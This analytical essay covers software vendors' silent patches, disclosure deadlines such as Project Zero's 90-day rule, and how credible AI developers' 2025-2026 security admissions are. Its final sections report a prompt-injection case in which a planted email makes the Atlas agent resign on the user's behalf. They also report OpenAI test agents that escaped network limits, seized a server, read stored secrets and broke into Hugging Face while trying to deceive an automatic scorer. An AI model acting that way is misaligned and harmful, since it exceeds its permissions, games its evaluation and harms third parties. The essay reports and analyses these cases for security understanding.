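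Microsoft spokesman Jerry Bryant also told MCPmag that combining fixes meant customers had to install fewer disruptive updates (*Criticism on Patch Process Thrown Microsoft's Way*, 2010). That is a good reason to put several fixes in one update, but it is not a reason to leave some of them out of the bulletin.

Customers used the bulletins to decide which updates to install first. Reavey advised them to install every update and use Microsoft's severity ratings to decide how soon. For customers who did that, Microsoft solved much of the problem by counting the variants when it set the rating. But Manzuik wrote that most of the large companies he knew almost completely ignored vendors' ratings and made their own, which they could not do properly without knowing what an update fixed. A company that could tolerate a brief mail outage might reasonably have put off MS10-024, because nothing in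 its title suggested that attackers could forge DNS replies.

Installing every update did not always help. The researcher Matthew Murphy told eWEEK about a flaw reported in 2002 in Visual Studio, Microsoft's toolkit for programmers. Microsoft eventually fixed the flaw without disclosing it, and the antivirus company Trend Micro unknowingly used the vulnerable code in its products.

### What the database counts included

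Microsoft used published flaw counts to promote SQL Server. On a web page that mocked Oracle's "Unbreakable" advertising, Microsoft attributed SQL Server's low count for 2003 to 2009 to its security programme. It stressed that the data came from NIST, the US standards agency, not from Microsoft. But NIST's vulnerability database is built on the CVE catalogue, and Microsoft did not give CVE numbers to the variants it found itself.

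Counting bulletins is an even cruder way to measure security. In *Behind The Scenes*, Microsoft engineer Hensing offered as evidence of better security that SQL Server 2000 had 16 bulletins in the two years before its third service pack and three in the 27 months after. The same article describes the search for variants, which the bulletins did not list. A single bulletin could also cover many flaws. MS02-020, from 2002, covered 15 in SQL Server under one CVE number.

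David Litchfield, who had embarrassed Oracle in 2001, made a more careful comparison in *Which database is more secure?* (2006). He set out to count only flaws that outside researchers had reported and the vendor had fixed. From December 2000 to November 2006, he listed 59 entries for SQL Server and 224 for Oracle's database. One SQL Server entry stands for a whole service pack that had no bulletin. The other 58 are flaws that share 32 CVE numbers, so counting CVE numbers instead would have nearly halved SQL Server's total.

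Litchfield meant to exclude flaws that either company had found itself, so Microsoft's unannounced variants should not have affected his result. The result could still be wrong if Microsoft had silently fixed flaws that outsiders reported, or if Oracle's list included flaws that Oracle had found itself.

Litchfield's company had consulted for Microsoft on security. Conover (2006) asked in *Which is more secure?*, a message to the Bugtraq mailing list, whether the company had privately found SQL Server flaws that Microsoft then fixed without a bulletin. Litchfield said it had not, which few people outside the two companies could have checked.

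The evidence conflicts on whether Oracle's list included flaws the company had found itself. Oracle's Duncan Harris told Vijayan (2006), in *Q&A*, that Oracle disclosed the flaws it found internally, that this partly explained its high numbers, and that his group discovered about 75% of the flaws it handled. Christey (2006), in *Which is more secure?*, writing as editor of the CVE catalogue, warned that such a difference in policy might inflate Oracle's total. Litchfield replied that every database entry in Oracle's alerts matched a publicly known flaw. The next day he wrote more cautiously that a few entries remained unexplained, but argued that these were far too few for Oracle to have both found about 75% of the flaws and disclosed the ones it found.

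If Harris was right that three quarters of Oracle's 224 entries were internal finds, excluding them would leave 56, slightly fewer than SQL Server's 59, and Microsoft's advantage over the whole period would disappear. But from the start of 2003, Litchfield's list has 205 entries for Oracle and four for SQL Server. Excluding three quarters of Oracle's entries would still leave about 51. If internal finds count for both companies instead, Microsoft would have needed about 200 unannounced fixes in SQL Server to match Oracle's count. eEye's and Core's examples were in other products, and the largest involved six unannounced fixes in one update. Unannounced fixes could therefore have exaggerated Microsoft's lead after 2002, but they probably did not create it.

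The counts also depend on how hard people looked. Christey pointed out that researchers who put ten times as much effort into one product might find ten times as many flaws. Harris thought the "Unbreakable" campaign had drawn researchers to Oracle. Litchfield said he knew good researchers studying SQL Server, but nobody had measured the effort spent on either product.

Disclosure policy can reverse a ranking based on flaw counts. Suppose vendor A fixes 100 flaws in a year and lists each under its own CVE number, including the 70 that its own staff found. Vendor B fixes 160 but lists only the 40 that outsiders reported, with two flaws under each CVE number, so the catalogue has 20 entries for B. B looks five times as secure as A, although it fixed 60% more flaws.

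An analyst who knew both policies could rank the vendors correctly by counting only the flaws that outsiders reported, 30 for A and 40 for B. But if outsiders had studied B half as hard and found only 20 flaws, B would look safer again. Vendor A also has little incentive to improve, because if it hires more testers and publishes what they find, its count will rise as its product becomes safer.

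## Disclosure deadlines and what they did to software vendors

Microsoft could leave fixes out of its bulletins when its own engineers had found the flaws, because nobody outside the company was waiting for an announcement. But an outsider who finds a flaw can publish it even if the vendor isn't ready. Between 2000 and 2014, first CERT/CC and then Google set fixed deadlines after which they would publish flaws.

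### From mailing lists to 45 days

In the 1990s many researchers practised full disclosure, posting what they knew about a flaw to a public mailing list such as Bugtraq, often before the vendor had heard of it. According to Telang and Wattal's *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (2005), one major aim was to force vendors to write more secure software. The paper quotes Jennifer Granick of Stanford University, who wanted information to flow as freely as in other sciences, and Scott Blake of the Organization for Internet Safety, who thought that telling even one person would lead people to start writing attacks. Blake's organisation recommended giving vendors 30 days to produce a patch.

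In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would publish every flaw 45 days after it was reported, whether or not the vendor had a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). It could publish earlier, for example, if attackers were already using the flaw, or later if the fix required changing an established standard. Menke (2000), in *CERT will publicize all new security vulnerabilities within 45 days*, reported that the first disclosures would come around 20 November. Some people thought 45 days was too long. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days", though he accepted that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy everyone. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets the period at 45 days, but the centre negotiates other dates with vendors when it has to.

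A year later Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, attacked full disclosure in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001). He blamed security researchers for helping the people who wrote Code Red, Nimda and three other worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer. According to a commentary from the University of Fribourg, he defined information anarchy as deliberately publishing "explicit, step-by-step instructions" for attacks, regardless of how people might use them. Culp wrote that all five worms exploited flaws for which such instructions were already widely available.

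The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001), a hostile opinion piece, said that large companies and security vendors welcomed the essay and nearly everyone else panned it. eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* accused Microsoft of blaming others for its own mistakes and summed up Culp's alternative as whispering the problem to Microsoft, "which will promptly patch the hole".

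Culp's evidence did not bear directly on deadlines. The Code Red worm, for example, spread because customers had not installed a patch that Microsoft had released about a month earlier. His alternative also depended on vendors acting promptly when nobody was pressing them. For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that under this arrangement many fixes took over six months and some never came.

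### Google's 90 days

Google formed Project Zero in 2014 to find serious flaws in widely used software, including its competitors'. The team gives a vendor 90 days to get a patch to users, and publishes the technical details on day 90 if there is no patch. Early on, it exposed unpatched flaws in Apple and Microsoft products this way. After the resulting controversy, Google added a 14-day grace period for vendors that commit to releasing a patch on a specific date within it, as MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) describes.

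At first Project Zero also published a flaw's details soon after the patch came out, when many users had yet to install it. Willis (2021) announced that it would now wait 30 days after an on-time patch before publishing. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a patch released on day 47, with the details published on day 77. If the vendor uses the grace period, the details come out on day 120. When attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90, with a possible three-day grace period.

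The deadline also puts pressure on vendors that dispute a report. If a vendor says it will not issue a patch, Project Zero publishes the details with the label "WontFix" and its assessment of the vendor's response. Project Zero reasons that a bug with no security importance doesn't need to be kept secret.

Since July 2025 Project Zero has also announced each report, on a trial basis, within about a week of sending it, naming the vendor, the product and the deadline but giving no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that the team increasingly studies components such as chip drivers, whose makers supply fixes to phone manufacturers rather than directly to users. A manufacturer that knows a fix is coming can prepare for it. Google's Big Sleep project, which uses AI to look for flaws, joined the trial.

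By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had counted 2,131 flaws under the 90-day rule and had published 95 of them before users had a patch. Vendors therefore met the deadline, including the grace period, in 95.5% of cases. This figure excludes flaws that vendors refused to fix, which made up 14 of the 376 that Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021.

The grace period accounts for much of this success. Before Google introduced it in February 2015, vendors missed the deadline for 35 of 204 flaws, or 17%. Since then they have missed the 90-day mark for 298 of 1,927, or 15%, but they patched 238 of those flaws within the extra two weeks. Some vendors may have used the extra time because it was available, and others because their monthly release fell a few days after the deadline.

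Schoen (2022) published results by vendor for flaws that Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021 and that the vendors had fixed:

| Vendor | Flaws fixed | Within 90 days | In the grace period | Later | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 84 | 73 | 7 | 4 | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 61 | 15 | 4 | 83 |
| Google | 56 | 53 | 2 | 1 | 44 |
| Linux | 25 | 24 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| Oracle | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 109 |
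| All vendors | 346 | 294 | 34 | 18 | 61 |

Oracle did worst, but on only seven flaws. Schoen attributed Microsoft's slow average partly to its practice of releasing updates once a month.

The average time vendors took to fix flaws reported by Project Zero fell from 67 days for those reported in 2019 to 52 for those reported in 2021, but Apple's average fell only from 71 to 64 and Google's rose from 49 to 53. With the 2019 mix of vendors held constant, about two thirds of the overall fall comes from vendors outside the four that received the most reports. Schoen acknowledged that this group's improvement might reflect a change in what the team chose to study. He also warned that vendors may handle Project Zero's reports faster than other people's because they know the team will publish. The averages are therefore a poor guide to how long vendors take to fix flaws reported without a deadline.

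### Whether publication makes vendors faster

Project Zero cannot show how quickly the same vendors would have fixed the same flaws without a deadline. Four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, which also houses CERT/CC, had approached the question with older data. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined CERT/CC's records with those of SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, and examined how long vendors took to patch flaws before and after the flaws became public.

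In one study, disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The 137% is the increase in the chance that a vendor releases a patch at a given moment for a flaw it has not yet patched. If that chance were 2% a day for a secret flaw, it would be about 4.7% a day for a public one. If the daily chance stayed constant, the average wait would drop from 50 days to about 21, a saving that happens to match the study's 29 days. Real vendors are less regular, but the example shows how the two findings can both be true.

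Arora and colleagues also found that vendors patched severe flaws sooner, that open-source projects patched faster than companies selling closed software, and that vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. The last result might mean that CERT/CC's contacts and analysis helped.

The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), reports that the instantaneous probability of a patch rises by nearly two and a half times. This is close to the earlier estimate of a 137% increase, which is 2.37 times the original probability. The journal abstract no longer gives a saving in days, but it adds that a second, publicly available data set gave consistent results.

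A blogger who reanalysed the researchers' released data from 2001 to 2003 first found the opposite. In The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a simple comparison shows that vendors took longer to patch public flaws than private ones. The blogger suggested that researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those first. To allow for this, he fitted a Cox model, a standard method for studying waiting times, and adjusted for severity, year, vendor size and whether the software was open source. He concluded that patches took about 35% longer when the flaw was private, and 63% longer in a revised model.

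That conclusion appears to have the sign backwards. In a Cox model of time to a patch, a positive coefficient means that patches come sooner. The blogger's coefficients for severe flaws and open-source software are positive, which agrees with Arora and colleagues only if positive means sooner. On this reading, his first model implies that vendors patched private flaws of average severity at about 2.8 times the rate of public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. Disclosure would then have been associated with slower patching in 2001 and 2002 and faster patching in 2003. The blogger called the quality of the model very poor.

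Arora and colleagues' finding deserves more weight than the blog post, since it passed peer review and held up when checked against other data. But the blog post shows how much the answer depends on adjusting for which flaws become public, and nobody chose those flaws at random. The economists also measured what happens after a flaw is public, whereas Project Zero's deadline works mostly before publication, because vendors want to avoid it.

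### The part of the damage that a vendor pays for

An economic model by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu from 2004 explains why a vendor might need the pressure. When attackers exploit a flaw, most of the damage falls on the vendor's customers. Telang and Wattal express the vendor's own cost in a formula, which in simplified form is:

vendor's cost = cost of patching + λ × customers' losses

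The Greek letter λ (lambda) stands for the share of customers' losses that the vendor also bears through lost sales, a damaged reputation or legal liability. It is higher when customers can easily switch to a competitor and are willing to. A vendor with a λ of 1 would weigh its customers' losses as heavily as its own.

Suppose a vendor can produce a patch in 30 days for $3 million, by taking engineers off other work, or in 90 days for $1 million. Even if the flaw stays secret, the extra 60 days would cost customers $4 million, because some attackers will find it independently. If λ is 0.25, the vendor bears $1 million of that loss and saves $2 million on the patch, so it waits. The quick patch would have cost the vendor and its customers less in total.

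Now suppose a researcher will publish on day 30. Leaving customers exposed to a public flaw for 60 days would cost them $12 million, of which the vendor would bear $3 million. The vendor therefore pays the extra $2 million to patch in time, and customers avoid the loss. But if λ is only 0.1, the vendor's share is $1.2 million, so it lets the deadline pass, and its customers lose three times as much as if the researcher had kept quiet. These figures are invented, but they show why a deadline can protect one vendor's customers and harm another's.

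Nobody can observe λ directly, so Telang and Wattal looked for signs of it in share prices. Their event study compared each vendor's share return on the day a flaw was announced with the return predicted from the market's movement. They collected 146 announcements from newspapers and industry sources such as CERT/CC, covering 18 listed vendors over more than five years. Investors had reasons not to react, since licence terms protected vendors from liability, buyers expected software to have flaws, and a patch often came with the announcement.

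Vendors lost an average of about 0.63% of their market value, or $0.86 billion, on the day a flaw was announced. The dollar figure implies an average company value of about $137 billion, so it mostly reflects the very largest vendors. The loss was about 0.8 percentage points greater if no patch was available. Losses were also larger for severe flaws and for flaws that could expose confidential data.

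This is the best direct evidence that announcing a flaw goes against a vendor's interest, and it justifies giving some extra credit to a vendor that announces one. The 0.63% penalty is modest, though, because technology shares often move by more than that on a day without news. The sample also consists of flaws that newspapers and industry sources chose to report, so a routine advisory probably lowers the share price by less.

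The extra loss when there is no patch helps to explain why deadlines work, since a vendor that misses one faces an announcement without a patch. Telang and Wattal found that investors punished a vendor no more severely when an outsider had discovered the flaw than when the vendor had. If so, a vendor gains nothing with investors by announcing its own discovery and can avoid the loss by fixing the flaw quietly, which helps to explain silent patches.

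Outsiders can have financial motives too. Telang and Wattal cite a 2004 Wall Street Journal report that vendors were looking for flaws in rivals' products in order to influence the rivals' share prices. In one case, a security company issued an alert about Check Point's firewall on the day Check Point usually held its annual investor conference. Google competes with Apple and Microsoft, so Project Zero could face the same suspicion. A fixed 90-day period gives Project Zero less room to choose a damaging moment, although it still decides which products to study.

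### Users who cannot yet patch

Critics of deadlines object that publishing an unpatched flaw gives attackers information while users can do little to protect themselves. Google Project Zero answers that the short-term effect on what attackers can do is neutral. It usually publishes only one of the several flaws that an attacker must combine to take over a modern device, and it argues that attackers skilled enough to supply the rest could generally have managed without the report. It also says that opportunistic attackers reuse flaws published at a missed deadline about as rarely as those published after a patch. It does not give the figures behind this comparison, which matters because Google is defending its own policy.

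Exposure is usually brief because a patch tends to arrive shortly after a missed deadline, but Google Project Zero's recent records include some long exceptions. Its *Reporting Transparency 2025* shows that Meta took 148 days to fix one flaw and Google took about 200 days to fix three in BigWave, a video component of its Pixel phones. The 2026 list, *Reporting Transparency*, showed six overdue flaws on 3 November. Five were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, and two of those, reported on 17 March, were 141 days past their deadline. By publishing these entries, Google at least showed that it does not hide its own missed deadlines.

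The comparison should also include the risk of waiting. Project Zero says that attackers regularly find the flaws it reports, though it can't know for certain when this has happened. Vendors sometimes expose users too. Programmers of open-source browsers make a fix publicly visible before users can install it, and a skilled attacker could study the fix in the meantime. Schoen found that this gap averaged 61 days for WebKit, the core of Apple's Safari, and 25 days for Google's Chrome.

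Deadlines also disadvantage people who report flaws without one. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others. It proposes that more researchers set deadlines, which would remove the advantage but might leave small vendors with more deadlines than they can meet. The team has made a few exceptions, granting longer extensions for 10 of 2,103 flaws, including a total of 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that affected much of the computer industry.

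On the available evidence, the case for deadlines is fairly strong when the vendor can patch in time and cares about bad publicity. It is weaker when a fix must pass through several companies before it reaches a phone, or when the vendor has little to lose from disclosure.

### What a deadline adds to a vendor's word

A vendor that has received a report can nearly always say "we are working on it". Diligent and negligent vendors say this equally readily, so the statement alone is hardly evidence of anything. A disclosure deadline adds a date by which the vendor must either have a patch or let the public see that it has none. To get the grace period, the vendor must also commit to a release date, and outsiders can later check whether it met that date.

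The WontFix rule similarly makes a vendor's claim that "this is not a security problem" better evidence than it would be if the report stayed secret. A vendor that privately thinks a flaw is serious has good reason not to dismiss it, because the details will become public and attackers may prove the vendor wrong. Project Zero says that vendors assess its reports much more carefully as a result and rarely disagree with it about severity.

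Early announcements help readers interpret a company's silence. On 3 November 2026 the public list had 44 open reports that had not reached their deadlines, 33 of them to Apple. Readers could not tell how serious these flaws were, but they knew that Apple had been informed. In Dye's model, companies with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for companies that have none, which they cannot do for flaws on the list.

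A vendor can meet a deadline with a poor fix. Project Zero has seen several first patches that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw, much like the Oracle patch that blocked only inputs containing a space. A vendor's release date also does not show when users were protected. Most fixes in the 2026 list have "Unknown" in the column for the first user device known to have received protection. Outsiders also cannot set a deadline for flaws that only the vendor's own staff have found.

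## OpenAI and Anthropic admit weaknesses, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, doubts that anyone will ever have a complete patch for prompt injection, although disclosure deadlines assume that the vendor can eventually write one. On 22 December 2025, it wrote that the problem, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", near the end of *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a blog post about a security update for its Atlas web browser. Atlas has an agent mode, in which the model reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf, often in accounts where the user is logged in. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent, for example by emailing the user, can try to give it orders.

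An admission like this sounds trustworthy because it makes the product look worse. How much it should change a reader's mind depends on what OpenAI lost by making it and what the reader already knew.

### What OpenAI said in December

Most of the post describes how OpenAI looks for attacks before criminals find them. It trained a language model to write prompt injections by reinforcement learning, a method in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever worked. The model submits a draft injection to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The model then revises and retests the draft several times before settling on a final version. OpenAI believes its attacker has an advantage over outsiders because they never see the agent's reasoning.

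OpenAI says the attacker learned to lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and found strategies that neither the company's human testers nor outside researchers had reported. In the one example OpenAI published, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the planted email, takes the instructions as genuine and resigns on the user's behalf.

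OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against its attacker and gave it to all Atlas users. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, OpenAI says the new version notices the planted email and asks the user what to do.

OpenAI was optimistic that this cycle of attack and repair could "continue to materially reduce real-world risk over time". "Continue" implies that the risk was already falling, but OpenAI gave no figures to show it. It published no attack success rate from before or after the update, and it did not say how many attacks its attacker had found or how often the attacker still succeeded after practising on the new agent. Tech Digest reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections.

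OpenAI almost certainly had some of these figures, because reinforcement learning cannot work unless something scores the attempts. Its silence is therefore more like that of Grossman and Milgrom's firms, which listeners know have a test score, than that of Dye's firms, which may not have one. Readers have reason to suspect that the numbers were unflattering. OpenAI may also have had an innocent reason for withholding them. An attacker that can read the agent's reasoning will probably succeed more often than a criminal would, so its success rate could mislead people. But Anthropic, a competitor, had recently taken a similar risk. The Decoder reports that Anthropic had shown Claude Opus 4.5, its most powerful model at the time, falling for targeted prompt attacks more than 30% of the time, though the report does not give the number of tries the attackers had.

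### Who had said it already

Security specialists had been discussing prompt injection since 2022, and OpenAI itself had largely acknowledged the problem when it launched Atlas on 21 October 2025. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the launch announcement mostly referred readers to a document about an earlier product. The next day Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, posted a longer explanation on X. He listed OpenAI's defences and then wrote that prompt injection "remains a frontier, unsolved security problem" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*). The post reached a wider audience when Fortune (2025) quoted it a day later.

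Willison tested one of the defences, a "Watch Mode" that Stuckey had described as pausing the agent on sensitive sites if the user switches to something else. He tried it on the programming site GitHub and on an online bank, and both times the agent kept working after he switched to another application. Two tries do not prove that Watch Mode never worked, but he learned more about Atlas from them than he could have from the word "unsolved".

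OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (7 November 2025) called the problem "hard, open" and compared it with scams, six weeks before the December post did the same. OpenAI added that it had not yet seen many attackers use the technique. That statement was more useful for estimating the danger, but only OpenAI could check it.

On 8 December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published an essay in which David C doubted that anything would ever remove the risk of prompt injection. He added that if a system could not tolerate the remaining risk, it might not be a good use for a language model. OpenAI's post appeared two weeks later, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* mentioned the British warning alongside it.

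OpenAI had therefore gone from calling the problem unsolved to calling it probably unsolvable. This was a real concession, since an unsolved problem might still be solved, but a government agency had already conceded the same thing.

### Whether the admission was against OpenAI's interest

OpenAI's honesty did bring it some unfavorable coverage. The Decoder said in its headline that the admission cast doubt on "the agentic AI vision", and argued in the article that agents were hard to justify for banking or confidential documents. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, said that everyday users could reasonably doubt whether the trade-off was worthwhile.

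But the post came two months after OpenAI released Atlas, too late to affect the launch. OpenAI also had little to gain from denying the problem. Researchers had already shown that a few words hidden in a Google Doc could manipulate the Atlas agent, and they would have had reason to do it again if OpenAI had claimed to have solved prompt injection. Like Harris's confession, the admission revealed little that others did not already know.

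OpenAI may also have benefited from comparing prompt injection with scams. The Decoder calls the comparison misleading, because scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, which training can reduce, while prompt injection exploits the way language models work, which only developers can change. People don't blame a browser company when a customer believes a fraudulent email. In a prompt injection, however, the attacker deceives OpenAI's product, and the customer who suffers the loss may have done nothing wrong.

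OpenAI ended the December post by advising users to keep the agent logged out where possible, read its requests for confirmation carefully, and avoid broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". The advice is sensible, but it makes users partly responsible for a weakness they cannot see. In October, Willison had called this an unfair burden to place on almost any user.

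OpenAI later used the comparison in a way that puts more of the work on developers. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu pointed out that companies expect customers to deceive some of their support staff, and therefore limit how much any employee can refund. Shadwell and Spânu wanted developers to limit agents in the same way, so that a successful deception does little damage. This is a fair answer to The Decoder, although OpenAI published it eleven weeks after the post that The Decoder was criticising.

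A well-informed reader learned little from the December admission. In the opening section's example, an admission of this kind had a likelihood ratio of 30 and moved a reader from 50% to about 97%. By December 2025, someone who had followed the subject might already have been at 97%. The same admission would have moved this reader only to about 99.9%, since odds of 97 to 3 multiplied by 30 are 970 to 1.

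The admission also doesn't show how often attacks on Atlas succeed, which matters more to a buyer. A developer can truthfully write that the problem will never be fully solved whether its agent obeys one malicious email in ten or one in ten thousand. If developers are equally likely to write this in either case, the likelihood ratio between the two possibilities is 1, and the statement gives the buyer no reason to change their estimate of the success rate.

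### Why it still helped, and what OpenAI has said since

Most people who install a browser do not read security blogs. They might really start at 50%, or they might never have thought about the question, so they could learn a good deal from a headline quoting OpenAI. The statement is also useful to specialists who already believed it. A security officer can show it to a manager who wants to give an agent access to the company's email. A buyer whose supplier claims to "stop" prompt injection can ask how the supplier managed something that OpenAI considers unlikely. The statement also makes it harder for OpenAI to advertise a complete solution later.

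OpenAI revealed more about its weaknesses when it changed its products than it did in its December post. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an optional setting, introduced for organisations in February and extended to personal accounts in June. It restricts browsing to stored copies of web pages and turns off other features, including Agent Mode and Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks. OpenAI explained that it disables some features entirely when it cannot give "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety", meaning guarantees that do not depend on the model making the right decision. The list of disabled features therefore shows where OpenAI does not fully trust its own defences.

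OpenAI also began to label certain features "Elevated Risk", among them internet access for its programming agent, Codex. It said that "the industry's" safeguards did not yet fully address the risks of these features, wording that spreads responsibility beyond OpenAI. It promised to remove a label once it decided that security had improved enough, but set no threshold that outsiders could check. In November 2026 TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had found a way around Lockdown Mode and that OpenAI had patched the flaw.

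In March 2026, Shadwell and Spânu of OpenAI reported that an attack on ChatGPT, which outside researchers had found in 2025, worked 50% of the time in testing when the user made one particular request. They also conceded that filters placed between an agent and the outside world usually fail to catch well-developed attacks. In October, according to Cross (2026), OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Sol model a score of 97.13% for resisting instructions hidden in outside material.

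If that 97.13% score is a share of attempts, about one attempt in 35 succeeded. If the attempts are also independent, an attacker who sends 24 different malicious emails has about an even chance of at least one succeeding. Willison had written in 2025 that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because a determined attacker keeps trying. The real risk could be higher or lower, depending on how good the attacks in the test were. But a buyer can at least use the figure in a calculation, dispute it and compare it with next year's.

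### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI admitted to internal events that most outsiders could not have known about. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. It wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a system of autonomous AI agents had carried out the entire attack, and that the company did not know which model powered them.

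OpenAI did not know at first that it was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools detected suspicious activity on OpenAI's own network. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found while investigating, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this as the moment when OpenAI found out that it was responsible.

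On 21 July, a day after reaching that conclusion, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had run the test without the safeguards it uses in its products. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in five days earlier, but OpenAI was the first to say publicly whose models had done it. OpenAI deserves credit for that, though it could hardly have kept the secret for long after telling Hugging Face.

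In its first statement OpenAI also wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the alert on 19 July, but it could easily have led readers to conclude that OpenAI's monitoring had worked. The agents had finished breaking into Hugging Face's systems six days before the alert, and OpenAI did not mention that it had missed earlier warnings. Several AI executives called for more detail, and Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

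OpenAI published that report on 26 August. Around 26 May, one of its teams had seen agents leaving messages for each other on an internal server and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders found that agents taking a hacking test were using the server to move through the network. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents were on the internet again the next day, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

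OpenAI concluded that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The dates support a harsher conclusion, because the staff who let the test continue on 27 June already knew that the agents were misusing the server and did not need hindsight to see a problem. OpenAI also admitted, in explanation, that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' messages in early July.

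This was much better evidence than the December post. In late July, a reader might have thought the odds that OpenAI had missed warnings were about even. Hugging Face could not have seen an alarm on OpenAI's network, and a company that had missed nothing would have had no reason to invent one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to another embarrassing detail in the report, that the agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool.

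OpenAI was under pressure when it published this. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company earlier that week and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI may have disclosed the missed warnings partly because it expected investigators to find them. In that case it deserves less credit for candour, but readers have more reason to believe its account, since lawyers could compare it with internal records.

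Independent reviewers checked only part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that research AI risks, about 1,300 records of the agents' activity, including their reasoning, and they published their own analysis on the same day. According to Forlini, their analysis corrected a common belief about the attack. OpenAI had written in July that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could deceive it.

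But OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only 7 to 13 July, so they did not review the warnings in May and June. OpenAI had little reason to make up the failures it reported from those months, but outsiders have only its word that there were no others. Forlini also noted that OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents, which would help readers judge how far OpenAI's instructions had encouraged them.

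Besides publishing a report, OpenAI tightened controls on its research systems in July "at the cost of research velocity". In August, Axios reported that the company was delaying the release of its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices. Outsiders can observe a delay more easily than a change in internal controls, and Anthropic also relied on a delay in November.

### Anthropic holds back its new models

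On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. In it he disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable, until it could improve the classifiers it uses to detect misuse. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that Anthropic thinks stronger models need.

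Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions and values). Some news reports conflated this delay with the release pause. The delay concerns a model that does not yet exist, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic explained the release pause by admitting that it had examined its filters and found them inadequate.

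Spence's model of education explains why such a pause is better evidence than a statement alone. A developer that held its models back would lose the same sales whether its filters were good enough or too weak, but only if they were too weak would it avoid the harm and blame that an early release might bring. Pausing therefore hurts a developer less if its admission is true. Outsiders can also partly check the pause, because they would notice if Anthropic released a new frontier model to the public.

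Outsiders cannot check the reason for the pause. A company with a late model or too little computing capacity could describe an unavoidable delay as a safety measure. Amodei wrote that the pause had pushed back some launches, but the passage Johnson quotes does not include the models' names, the length of the delays, a definition of the standard or the classifiers' results. Without those last two, Anthropic can end the pause whenever it decides the classifiers are good enough. Some outsiders may be able to judge that decision, because Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models.

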